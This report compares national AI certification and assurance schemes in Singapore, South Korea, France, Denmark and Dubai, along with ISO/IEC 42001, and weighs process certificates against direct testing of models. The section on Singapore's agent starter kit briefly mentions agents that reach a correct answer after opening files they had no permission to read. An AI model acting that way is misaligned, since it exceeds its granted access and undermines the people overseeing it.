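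At Changi General Hospital, an expert's knowledge also helped to locate errors. The application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up care under a published guideline. Softserve first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer. It then compared the extracted facts with the expert's list, and separately ran those facts through the guideline's fixed decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. This helped distinguish errors in reading the report from errors in applying the guideline. Both extra checks used ordinary code, which reduced reliance on a judge model.

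The foundation also advised testers to decide what to test before running any tests, set aside time to create test data, check the steps inside an application and use judge models with caution. Participants asked for common standards, more automation and accreditation of testers. Several participants sell tests and would gain from these measures, but their argument for standards is sound, because a buyer cannot compare two testers' reports if the testers can examine the same application and reach different results.

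### From the pilot to accredited testers

The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). Deployers and testers agree on commercial terms between themselves, then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the foundation publishes. Readers can learn about testing methods from these studies, but a company is unlikely to help write one that makes its product look unsafe.

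By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The foundation presented 13 new case studies that month, including ones on a clinical chatbot for junior doctors and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. The total therefore probably includes the pilot's 17 applications, which would mean the sandbox added only 13 in its first ten months.

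Singapore's digital minister announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), an article on the national investment agency's website, explains that companies had no clear definition of a qualified tester. The programme started in October 2026, and the AI Verify Foundation has announced the first accredited firms.

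The foundation checks whether a firm can competently perform the tests it offers, using guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also examines the firm's finances, capacity and track record, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. It charges no fees, so it has no direct financial reason to approve weak applicants. Its independence is still open to question because Resaro, which showed early interest in accreditation, is also a leading member of the foundation.

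Accreditation covers a firm for a defined set of tests. Under the terms of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". An accredited firm's findings do not cover later changes to the application. Buyers could easily overlook these limits, especially when they read in a headline that the scheme "certifies" testers.

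Singapore has published guidance on testing AI agents before offering any certificate for them. Google and three Singaporean agencies ran a separate trial of agents and published the results on 20 May 2026. Law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026), reports promise for automation and public services but risks in oversight, security and privacy. On 14 October, IMDA released a second starter kit, for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) links the kit to reports of agents acting in unintended ways. The kit's tests cover which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes, because an agent can produce a correct final answer after opening files it had no permission to read.

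| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Project Moonshot | Available since May 2024 |
| Sandbox for outside testing | Operating since July 2025 |
| Starter Kit for text applications | Version 1.0 published in January 2026 |
| Accreditation of testing firms | Operating since October 2026 |
| Starter kit for agents | Published in October 2026 |
| Benchmarks on Singapore's facts, law and harmful content | In development in January 2026, promised for that year |
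| Public rankings that compare applications | A long-term possibility, with no date |
| Safety label or certificate for applications | None found |

Formal standards have advanced further for companies than for applications. The Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body, has run a programme for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 since February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). IMDA calls the Starter Kit a first step towards standards for testing applications, but has not set a date for a certificate based on it.

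## South Korea: the trustworthiness certificate for AI products

South Korea certifies AI applications themselves, unlike Singapore, which accredits the firms that test them. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, runs the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT) with the Ministry of Science and ICT. Known holders include a language model, a job-interview service and a provincial government. The AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026 and gives certified products priority in some public purchasing.

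### From guidebook to certificate

In May 2021 the ministry published a strategy for trustworthy AI and gave TTA the main role in working out how to evaluate AI for trustworthiness. TTA told the American standards agency NIST that it was developing requirements, techniques for meeting them, and test methods (*Response to NIST RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2021).

In 2022, the Ministry of Science and ICT and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) published a draft guidebook for developers, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회, 2022). Developers could choose the parts that suited their product and working conditions. The 2023 edition for general use had 67 items to verify, and NIST (2024) published a table linking each item to its AI Risk Management Framework.

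On 6 December 2023 the ministry and TTA adopted a standard that sets out requirements for trustworthy AI systems. This is a firmer basis for a certificate than a guidebook from which each developer decides which items to apply. According to *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, it was the first Korean industry standard on the subject. It builds on the national AI ethics principles of 2020 and six guidebooks for particular sectors, and it covers a system from planning and data collection through to deployment and monitoring. CAT's requirements probably derive from this standard, since TTA helped to write it and awards the certificate.

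TTA helps write the rules, examines applicants and issues the certificate. In Malta and Germany, applicants hired an auditor from the market and could in principle look for a lenient one. South Korean applicants can't do this because TTA is the only examiner. However, TTA is also best placed to notice weak requirements, and it would have to find them in rules it helped write.

### What the requirements cover

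FortyTwoMaru, a generative AI start-up, had to meet 11 detailed requirements to get its language model certified, according to Asia Business Daily's *FortytwoMaru, First in Korea to Obtain AI Reliability Certification*. The software company Muhayu described the examination differently when it announced a certificate under CAT 1.0. In Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0*, it refers to six attributes but lists nine: safety, security, resilience, explainability, bias and fairness, accountability, transparency, stability, and robustness. Some of these may be sub-headings or near-synonyms.

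Applicants could show some of these properties with documents alone, but others require measurements. The evidence in this table is an invented example for software that scores job interviews.

| Property | What a document could show | What a measurement could show |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Which manager answers complaints about scores | Little that a document doesn't |
| Transparency | That applicants receive a notice about the software | How many applicants understood the notice |
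| Explainability | Which factors the company says affect a score | Whether changing one of those factors changes the score |
| Bias and fairness | That the company has a policy on checking for bias | The gap in scores between men and women who give the same answers |
| Robustness | That staff have instructions for bad recordings | How far scores move when someone adds background noise |
| Security | A list of possible attacks and countermeasures | The share of attempted attacks that succeed |

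Both announcements emphasize the middle column. Muhayu said that CAT evaluates factors such as a system's risk management and governance structure, and Asia Business Daily describes a check on whether governance, transparency and accountability are in place. CAT may still involve measurements, since TTA was already working on test methods in 2021 and robustness would be hard to judge seriously without measuring it. But a list of properties doesn't include the pass threshold. An employer who reads that an interview service passed on "bias and fairness" cannot tell whether TTA would have accepted a gap between men and women of 2 points or 15.

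Muhayu's nine properties do not include accuracy. Suppose an interview tool gives higher scores to people who speak quickly. It scores the same recording the same way every time, its explanation is truthful, men and women speak equally fast, and the company discloses all this to applicants. The tool could do well on all nine properties and still be useless for choosing an accountant. TTA may cover accuracy under another heading, but employers should ask, because they first need to know whether the scores predict good work.

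### A language model and a job interviewer

FortyTwoMaru announced its certificate on 6 November 2024 and described it as the first in Korea for a large language model. The certified model, LLM42, is lightweight, meaning it needs relatively little computing power.

A language model's certificate covers only the model, not what developers build around it, so Singapore tested whole applications. If a bank built a customer chatbot on LLM42, it could truthfully advertise the chatbot as "built on a certified model", and many customers would think the chatbot itself was certified.

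Muhayu's certified product, Monster, is a finished application. According to Venture Square, it holds conversational interviews with job applicants and judges in real time both what they say and how they come across. The certificate therefore covers something closer to what an employer buys.

Monster is also harder to test for bias than a tool that assesses only text. In the Singapore pilot, Asenion used identical answers from invented candidates. That method is not enough for software that also assesses manner, because the software might mark people down for a stammer or for avoiding eye contact. A thorough test would need recordings in which the words stay the same and the delivery changes, and people who can judge which differences matter for the job.

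### A certificate for a provincial government

On 15 May 2026 TTA announced its first CAT certificate for "AI governance", which went to the government of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reports that TTA used ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI, and examined five areas: decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management.

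Gyeonggi had made its governor ultimately responsible for AI, with a committee to advise, an AI bureau to manage the work overall and individual offices to carry it out. These arrangements are useful because someone has to be able to stop a system that is treating residents badly. But TTA examined the organisation, so its certificate is only indirect evidence about any particular AI system Gyeonggi runs.

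The name CAT now covers a model, an application and the management of a public body. These differ so much that readers can learn little from the mark unless they know its scope.

### What the AI Basic Act offers

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in the official English list of contents from KLRI (2026), the state's legislation research institute. The Act mainly concerns "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, energy, education and hiring.

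Certification remains voluntary even for high-impact AI. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, quotes the Act's provision that providers "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance" (it cites Article 31, but the official headings place certification in Article 30). Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) explains that, under the Act, state agencies are to consider certified high-impact AI first when purchasing. The firm advises companies that want such contracts to prepare for certification early.

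Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reported in November 2025 that the government also planned to help companies pay for testing, certification and impact assessments. This should help small companies most, since the price of an examination is a bigger burden for a firm with one product than for a conglomerate.

The Act also contains two other preferences that could compete with the one for certified products. First, Article 35 gives priority to high-impact products that have undergone an assessment of their impact on fundamental rights. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes this as an assessment that companies are encouraged to conduct. If suppliers can conduct it without an outside examiner, they may get a similar advantage with less scrutiny.

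The second is a general preference for AI products, added by an amendment to the Act. The ministry published a draft decree on the details in May 2026 and planned to bring it into force on 21 July. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a product qualifies under the draft if an industry association confirms that it uses AI. The ministry can add other products by public notice.

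| Basis for priority | Products covered | What the supplier must show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 30 | High-impact AI | The product has passed verification or certification |
| Article 35 | High-impact AI | The product has been through an impact assessment |
| Article 16, as amended | AI products in general | The product uses AI |

TTA was to share the technical review for the general preference, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. A supplier could therefore hold a confirmation that involved TTA but does not show that its product is trustworthy. A hurried purchasing officer could easily mistake that confirmation for CAT.

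The same amendment weakens another reason officials might insist on a certificate, which is to protect themselves. Officials who buy or use AI that causes a loss are exempt from liability unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A certificate could still be evidence of care if a high-impact system went badly wrong, but in ordinary purchases the exemption reduces the official's personal risk whether or not the product is certified.

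### A certificate and the legal duties

Providers of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, ensure human oversight and keep documents proving they have done so. They should be able to reuse some of their CAT paperwork, since Muhayu's account of the examination also begins with risk management. But Shin & Kim describe priority in purchasing as the benefit of certification, and mention no exemption from these duties for certified products. A certificate is best understood as supporting evidence that a company may show to the ministry, which must still judge whether it complies.

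The Act has so far increased the reward for passing certification, but the threat of enforcement gives companies little reason to seek such evidence yet. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $21,000, and the government has deferred them for at least a year. According to DigitalToday, the ministry also plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

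Separate safety duties apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad and serious risk to fundamental rights. A lightweight model like LLM42 is very unlikely to meet these criteria, so its certificate does not show how TTA would examine a frontier model.

### Criticism and the government's reply

Korean companies complain mainly about the Act's scope. One industry official told DigitalToday that there was "still a lot of confusion about who becomes subject to regulation". This affects certification too, because a company that doesn't know whether its product is high-impact can't know whether a certificate would earn it priority. The government says it has kept obligations to the necessary minimum, and points to the delay in fines and to a support desk where experts advise companies confidentially. Companies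 can also ask the ministry to rule on whether a product is high-impact.

ITIF, a US think tank that favours innovation, makes a more fundamental criticism. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) approves of the Act's national strategy and broadly of its industrial policy, but calls the regulatory mandates blunt. It objects to the duties on high-impact AI, which prescribe plans and assessments more than results. The same objection would apply to CAT to the extent that companies can pass by submitting documents. The ministry could answer, as Singapore's IMDA does, that no single threshold suits every use, but it could still require companies to measure and publish their own error rates.

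### Competing marks

CAT is one of several Korean marks for AI, some of which TTA issues itself.

- In June 2025 the Norwegian testing company Nemko announced that it would work on an AI trust mark with KSA, a Korean standards association, according to Nemko Digital (2025).
- Kiwa's *AI•SW Safety Certification Service* advertises a certificate that the company offers with the testing firm Testworks and an industry federation. It calls this the world's first safety certification system for AI and software.
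- TTA began a separate certification service for AI in manufacturing in August 2026. 홍 (2026), in *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행*, reports that it covers quality and trustworthiness from the preparation of data to operation.
- KIAT, a public agency that promotes industrial technology, received a mark as an "AI ethics compliance institution" in October 2026. It had written internal rules on checking AI output, managing data and assigning responsibility, according to 이 (2026), in *공공기관에서 AI가 만든 결과물 검증 책임은 사람에게*.

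Suppliers choose the mark and will be tempted by whichever is cheapest and easiest to get, though more choice could help if the marks competed on rigour. The heading of Article 30 refers to certification in general and doesn't name CAT. If purchasing officers treat all certificates alike, a supplier that failed one examination could try another, and having TTA as the sole examiner for CAT would offer little protection. The government could prevent this by publishing which certificates count and what each one tests.

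At the start of 2026, TTA declared that it wanted to become a leading specialist in AI reliability (DigitalToday, 2026). Issuing more kinds of certificate would serve that ambition, whether or not buyers can easily tell them apart.

Some Korean evaluators test AI services directly. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ “대출 된다”는 AI 오답 잡는다…셀렉트스타의 'AI 안전검사' 현장*, describes how Selectstar, a private company, designs tests for services that businesses use and attacks those services to find weaknesses. The headline refers to catching an AI that wrongly tells someone a loan is available. The state's AI Safety Institute is building a national system for safety evaluation. A bank worried about its chatbot would probably learn more from a list of the chatbot's errors than from a general mark of trustworthiness, although the mark would be more useful in advertising.

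### Why applicants want the certificate

CAT has three named holders, more than Malta's AI certificate, which has no known holder. Those three names are not enough to establish how many CAT certificates have been issued or whether the scheme is popular.

The dates don't support the purchasing preference as FortyTwoMaru's reason for seeking certification for LLM42. The company announced its certificate seven weeks before the National Assembly passed the Act and more than a year before the preference took effect. The planned subsidies came even later. FortyTwoMaru may have anticipated the law, since Future of Privacy Forum counts 20 AI governance bills introduced between June and November 2024. The preference also doesn't explain why Gyeonggi applied, because the province had no product to sell.

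Publicity better explains both cases. FortyTwoMaru presented itself as the first company with a certified language model, and Gyeonggi's certificate was the first for governance. Being first is newsworthy even if few buyers know what the examiner checked. Each further certificate is less newsworthy, so later applicants will need another reason to apply, and the preference under the Act may then matter more.

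CAT may also be easy to pass. Successful applicants' announcements don't show whether it is, because companies rarely announce failures. TTA could answer the question by publishing how many applicants it has turned down and which requirements they failed to meet.

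## France, Denmark and Dubai: certificates for processes and companies

TTA certified how Gyeonggi's provincial government manages AI, not how well its systems work. France, Denmark and Dubai have whole schemes that similarly certify processes or companies. LNE, the French state's testing laboratory, certifies the way a company develops AI. The Danish D-seal is a label for companies that handle data responsibly, and the Dubai AI Seal sorts AI companies into tiers. Holders can usually replace a model without applying again, which is useful because the technology changes every few months, but buyers learn little from the certificate about the model they are getting.

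### France: certifying how a company builds AI

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) belongs to the state and answers to the industry ministry, but it earns most of its money commercially. Government inspectors de Mercey and Pillet (2025) report in *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* that its own income makes up almost 80% of its revenue, and that its accounts keep the state grant out of commercial work, including certification. Applicants for the AI certificate therefore pay for it themselves.

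In 2020 LNE formed a working group of developers, evaluators and users to write the standard, and it launched the certificate in July 2021. Like TTA in South Korea, LNE owns the scheme, carries out the audits and issues the certificates. The standard applies to any software that uses machine learning and covers four processes. The sample requirements below come from *AI Processes Certification* (2023), a presentation by Delaborde, the head of LNE's AI evaluation department.

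| Process | Sample requirements |
|---|---|
| Design | Written specifications; acceptance criteria agreed with the customer; a first risk analysis |
| Development | Representative, well-labelled data; independent training and test data; checks that the model has not simply memorised its training examples |
| Evaluation | A written test protocol; separate roles for developers and evaluators; checks of robustness; tests in real operating conditions |
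| Maintenance | Control over anything the model learns after launch; a way to inform users and hear from them |

Some of these are demanding. Engineers who have spent a year on a model are poor judges of it, so having someone else evaluate it is a safeguard, and one that a customer could never verify by using the product. Applicants must also measure performance and robustness, but LNE sets objectives without prescribing technical solutions, and the developer and its customer agree on the threshold. For example, a model that finds 70% of cracks is good enough if the road authority accepts that rate. The scheme also provides for a product sheet, on which the developer tells customers the system's intended use, performance, limits and risks. A customer who reads it may learn more than the public does from a German audit notice.

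LNE first reviews the application, then visits the company and records where it falls short. A committee makes the final decision and, according to Delaborde's outline, can grant a certificate despite minor shortcomings. LNE's *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a brochure from March 2024, sets out follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months and a renewal audit after three years.

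Delaborde states that the certificate is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". In Delaborde's view, certifying products would be difficult because sectors differ, testing is expensive and suitable test methods are lacking. LNE's sales page, *Certification of processes for AI*, nevertheless tells developers that they can "guarantee the performance of their algorithms or systems", a claim that a process audit cannot support.

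Certificate holders sometimes blur this distinction. On the same page, a manager at the road builder Colas writes that certifying "our Infracare solution" reassured potential customers, although LNE certifies the processes behind such a product. In DataLab Group's *Responsible and trustworthy AI* (2024), the AI team of the bank Crédit Agricole puts its certificate under a heading about certified AI systems, then explains that LNE certified its method.

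LNE's page quotes three certificate holders, Colas, the DataLab and Axionable. Axionable, an AI consultancy with about 50 employees, received the first certificate. The DataLab followed in February 2023, after a year's work, and Crédit Agricole's *The Group Datalab* calls it the third certified organisation in France. Web searches found no full list of holders, so there may be more. LNE also advertises more than 950 evaluations of AI systems, but those are testing jobs, not certification audits of companies.

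Axionable, the first company to hold the certificate, had helped to write the standard, together with Orange, Schneider Electric, Thales, Michelin and others, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. LNE had good reason to consult companies that build AI, because they know which controls are practical, but Axionable's involvement gave it an advantage over later applicants.

LNE has some incentives to grant certificates. De Mercey and Pillet report that department heads and sales staff earn bonuses that depend on profit margins. LNE's contract with the state for 2025 to 2029 also tracks the number of certificates it issues against its own standards, including the AI standard. Public ownership has therefore not removed the usual conflict of interest, but this doesn't prove that LNE's audits are lenient, and with about 5,000 customers it has a reputation to protect.

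LNE still offers the certificate. In September 2025 the inspectors, assessing all of LNE's AI work, found the research lively but said commercial returns were slow to arrive. Much of that work is now direct testing. LNE's simulation platform can run a robot's software through millions of variations of a virtual environment, and its *Rapport d'activité 2025* describes studies of how language models perform in different languages. Although LNE is a public laboratory that can measure how AI behaves, companies can earn its AI certificate without LNE testing their models.

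### Denmark: one label, different criteria

The D-seal covers both IT security and responsible use of data. Invest in Denmark's *Denmark Is Launching New Labelling Program for IT-Security* presents it as a key part of the national AI strategy, but most of the label concerns data in general, and companies that use no AI can hold it.

The Danish state started the project, but a private organisation runs the label. The Danish Business Authority commissioned a prototype from the design company KL.7, which published the results as *Afrapportering fra sprintforløb til udvikling af prototype for ny datamærkningsordning* (2019). In a presentation, the private organisation's director, Mikael Jensen, lists its backers as the Danish Industry Foundation, three business associations and the Danish Consumer Council, with support from the Business Authority. Jensen also describes the label as a marketing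 tool for companies.

Every holder displays the same mark, but according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the number of criteria a company must meet depends on its size, business model, use of data and IT, and impact on people. In a hypothetical case, two companies have eight employees each. One sells garden furniture online and stores names and addresses, and the other sells software that ranks job applicants. The second should have to meet more criteria because it holds more sensitive data and can affect whether someone finds work.

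This is fair to small firms, which would otherwise have to prepare for risks they don't create. But it makes the label harder to interpret, because a visitor to the two websites sees identical marks.

Companies that develop software and use or develop algorithms and AI must also meet the data-ethics criteria, whatever their size. According to DataEthics.eu's *Danish labeling program for digital accountability*, one criterion is that companies should recognise that people have empathy, will and creativity and are more than a data process, and that people should come before machines and be the main beneficiaries of data processing. It is hard to see how an applicant could fail this. The job-ranking company could write a sincere policy on human uniqueness and still sell a model that ranks good candidates at the bottom.

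UNIwise supplies the education sector and was developing a product that uses AI. It told the OECD that, to meet the criteria, it could reuse many documents from its work on ISO 27001, the information security standard. The main addition it mentions is a formal data ethics policy. This policy may well influence later decisions about the product, but UNIwise reports no measurement of the product itself.

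The early plans relied heavily on companies' own declarations. DataEthics.eu's *Danish Companies Behind Seal For Digital Responsibility* criticised the prototype for having no independent auditing or governance. The plans that Cihon and colleagues later assessed included limited audits. Both descriptions predate the launch, and the launched scheme may check more. Under either plan, any checks would have covered a company's practices but not its models.

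When Denmark's seal launched in 2021, Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech* reported a budget of 18 million kroner and more than 50 companies going through the process, a count that shows early interest rather than uptake.

### Dubai: a seal for AI businesses

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, part of the government's Dubai Future Foundation, introduced the Dubai AI Seal in April 2025. The centre writes the rules and assesses applicants, and other parts of the same government are among the main buyers. Applying is free.

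The tiers run from E, the lowest, up to A and then S. According to the scheme's official page, Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal*, a company's tier depends on its activities and services, its current and future projects, and its economic contribution to the AI sector. The listed criteria do not include the accuracy of a company's models. According to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan directs creation of Dubai AI Seal for businesses* (2025), the top tier means "the highest impact on Dubai's AI economy".

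*Dubai Launches 'Dubai AI Seal' to Promote Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the audit firm BABL AI, includes the expertise of a company's AI staff among the criteria, alongside its projects and partnerships. Staff expertise is the closest thing to a technical criterion. It makes a good product more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and none of these criteria requires anyone to run the product.

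The seal can still be useful. In an earlier version of its page, the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence promised that only businesses that "genuinely provide AI technology" would receive it. Suppose 100 companies want to sell an AI system to a government agency. Forty have good systems, each worth 100 to the agency, and forty have poor ones, each worth 40. The other twenty sell ordinary software as AI, and it is worth nothing to the agency. An agency that picks at random gets a system worth 56 on average. If the seal excludes those twenty companies, the average rises to 70.

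That is a real gain, but the agency still can't tell a good system from a poor one, so Akerlof's "market for lemons" problem remains. If the poor systems come from the larger companies, an agency that prefers higher tiers will do worse than one that ignores tiers.

Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* reports that the emirate's finance department wants government bodies to restrict contracts for AI services and consultancy to companies that hold the seal. The announcement describes this both as urging and as an instruction, so it is unclear whether an agency may still hire a company without the seal. Either way, Dubai goes further than South Korea, where certified products get priority but others can still compete. Participation is legally voluntary, as Varghese (2025) says in *UAE goes AI*, but a consultancy that depends on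 government work has little practical choice.

The government presented the first seals in April 2025, and 325 companies had applied by 15 May, according to Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*. This figure does not show how many companies hold a seal. The quick demand does support the view that buyers decide whether a scheme spreads, since the seal offered access to public contracts. It was also free, unlike Malta's certificate, so companies had little to lose by applying.

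### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies behind it

Companies that want a certificate foreign customers will recognise can use ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard to which Singapore has mapped AI Verify. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews it uses to control its use of AI. AgrifoodTEF's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001* lists risk management, assessments of AI's impact and control over a system's life cycle among the main requirements. The standard also applies to organisations that only use AI, so a bank that rents its chatbot from another company can hold the certificate. LNE issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as well as its own. LNE's own standard covers engineering in more detail, for example how a developer guards against a model memorising its training data.

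A company hires a certifier, because the international bodies that wrote the standard do not certify anyone. A national accreditation body checks the certifier against two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists both standards as part of the American accreditation programme.

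One of the AI rules bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board. This addresses a weakness in the German audits, where providers usually have a readiness assessment with the firm that will audit them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a certifier is also giving advice. In *ISO 42001 certification*, the laboratory LNE offers to issue the certificate and to "support you in this process". That may only mean guiding applicants through the paperwork, but a buyer could reasonably ask what the support includes.

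Accreditation came well after the standard. In 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, ran a pilot in which seven certifiers were close to completing the process and twelve more had applied. The British Standards Institution (BSI, unrelated to the German cybersecurity agency with the same initials) was the first to succeed. By March 2026 the British BSI (2026) had accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies.

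Certifiers can also sell certificates without accreditation. In a press release reproduced by the Association for Advancing Automation as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, the British Standards Institution warns of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. As an accredited certifier, it benefits from this warning, but it is right that two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can have very different amounts of scrutiny behind them. Buyers should look for the name of an accreditation body as well as the certifier's.

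Even with the best accreditation, nobody has to measure the model's errors independently. The accreditation body examines the certifier, and the certifier examines how the company manages AI.

### A certified company with a poor model

Suppose a company maintains 1,000 lifts and uses a model to predict which will break down in the coming month. The model flags 60 lifts, and 20 of them break down. Another 30 break down without being flagged, so the model catches 20 of the 50 breakdowns, or 40%.

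The company manages this model well. It has an AI policy and a manager responsible for the model, and it has assessed the danger of people getting trapped. It compares predictions with breakdowns every month. Its target is to catch 35% of breakdowns, because its previous model caught 30%. An auditor who inspects the records finds a documented target, regular measurements and a result above the target, so the company gets its certificate.

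If the company had set a stricter target of 60%, its records would show that it missed the target, investigated why and perhaps planned to install a better model in six months. An auditor could still certify the company, because a management system is supposed to find problems and assign someone to fix them, and this one would have done both. About 180 breakdowns would occur without warning during those six months.

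A competitor with no certificate and untidy records might have a model that catches 45 of the 50 breakdowns. A building owner who relied on the certificate to choose between them would get the worse predictions.

A certifier of the system itself would run the model on past maintenance records and count its mistakes. If the pass threshold were 60%, the first company's model would fail however good the paperwork was, and the competitor's would pass. But this test would not check whether the competitor monitors its model after launch. If nobody does, and new lifts with different motors make the model useless next year, the building owner might be the first to notice.

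Auditors usually work from samples, so they can also miss a bad model in an organisation that has many. Suppose a company has 20 models, one of them bad, and an auditor looks closely at the records of three each year. The chance of examining the bad one in the first year is 15%. Even if the auditor picks three models not yet checked every year, the chance of finding it within three years is only 45%.

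The certificate is still useful to a customer who asks for the company's measurements. A company that measures its model every month has the 40% figure on file, and a refusal to share it would be informative. Without a certificate, the customer can't be sure that anyone has calculated it.

### Why good processes might matter more than a good model

Defenders of process certificates argue that good working methods carry over to new models, whereas a test result applies only to the model tested. LNE, for example, says its certificate shows that an organisation can produce trustworthy AI "over the long term". Crédit Agricole goes further and says that all of the DataLab's current and future AI projects comply.

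The argument is strongest for developers that update often. A lender that retrains its model every month releases 36 versions during the three years of an LNE certificate. Suppose careless developers get one release in five wrong and careful ones get one in twenty. Over the three years, a careless developer would release about seven bad versions and a careful one about two. If both started with a good version, testing only that first version would not show which developer was careful.

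A process can also incorporate lessons from earlier work. The DataLab's researchers found that AI models for reading documents are easy to attack, and that training them on examples of such attacks is an effective defence. If the team makes that training a standard step, every later document model benefits.

But the careful developer in the example still releases two bad versions, and its certificate doesn't show which ones. A process certificate is therefore better evidence for choosing a supplier for several years than for deciding whether to switch on this month's update. A hospital or bank has to make both decisions, and for the second it needs a test of the update itself. Such a test is most important when a developer moves to a new kind of model, because a process that worked for document-sorting software may lack the checks needed for a chatbot.

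The argument also depends on companies continuing to follow the process. Annual audits help, but the DataLab describes itself as a team of 19, so a few departures could change how carefully it applies its method between audits.

It is also not settled how much better certified companies are. The figures of one in five and one in twenty above are invented. The closest real evidence is still the research on the environmental standard ISO 14001, where certification may partly have attracted firms that were already well run. The same could easily be true of AI, where some of the leading laboratories now hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

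## Whether certified systems failed later

No AI certification scheme is known to publish enough data to show whether its certificate holders fail less often than others. The search for this report found one certificate holder with a serious incident, OpenAI in 2026, but the certificate's public scope does not establish that it covered what went wrong. Better evidence comes from TRUSTe, an American privacy seal for websites. A researcher who measured how sites behaved found that those with the seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites.

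### Matching incidents to certificates

An incident counts against a certificate only if it involves the system or organisation the certificate covers and happens while the certificate is valid. If a bank's loan model discriminates, for example, that is not evidence against a certificate that covers only the bank's chatbot.

One can look for later failures by searching for each certificate holder's name in the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported AI failures), the OECD's incident monitor, regulators' decisions and the news. These sources overlap. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, the OECD monitor collects its cases automatically from news reports. A fault known only to a supplier and its customer is therefore unlikely to appear there.

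The database search covered only one certificate holder, OpenAI, so whether other holders' systems failed later is unknown. It did not cover the eight AI certificate holders known by name in the German, South Korean and French schemes (Cognigy, Deutsche Telekom, FortyTwoMaru, Muhayu, the Gyeonggi government, Axionable, Crédit Agricole's DataLab and Colas), or any Danish or Dubai holder. Malta has no known holder and Singapore issues no certificate for AI systems, so neither had a holder to look up.

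### Which frontier companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

CEPA, a think tank, names six large AI companies that hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The table shows what each company says its certificate covers.

| Company | Stated scope | Earliest date found | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Announced 18 December 2024 | Not found |
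| Anthropic | Listed for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Announced 13 January 2025 | Schellman |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Listed by 10 June 2026 | Not found |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Not found | Not found |
| AWS | The services listed on the certificate | Not found | Schellman |
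| IBM | Granite language models | Not found | Not found |

The Google entry combines Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* with Manfra's (2024) announcement, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its "AI management system" without listing products, but an Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products. Microsoft describes one certification for its Azure models and Security Copilot, and describes audits of its office assistants separately. IBM's stated scope is the narrowest, covering a single family of models. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refer readers to the certificate.

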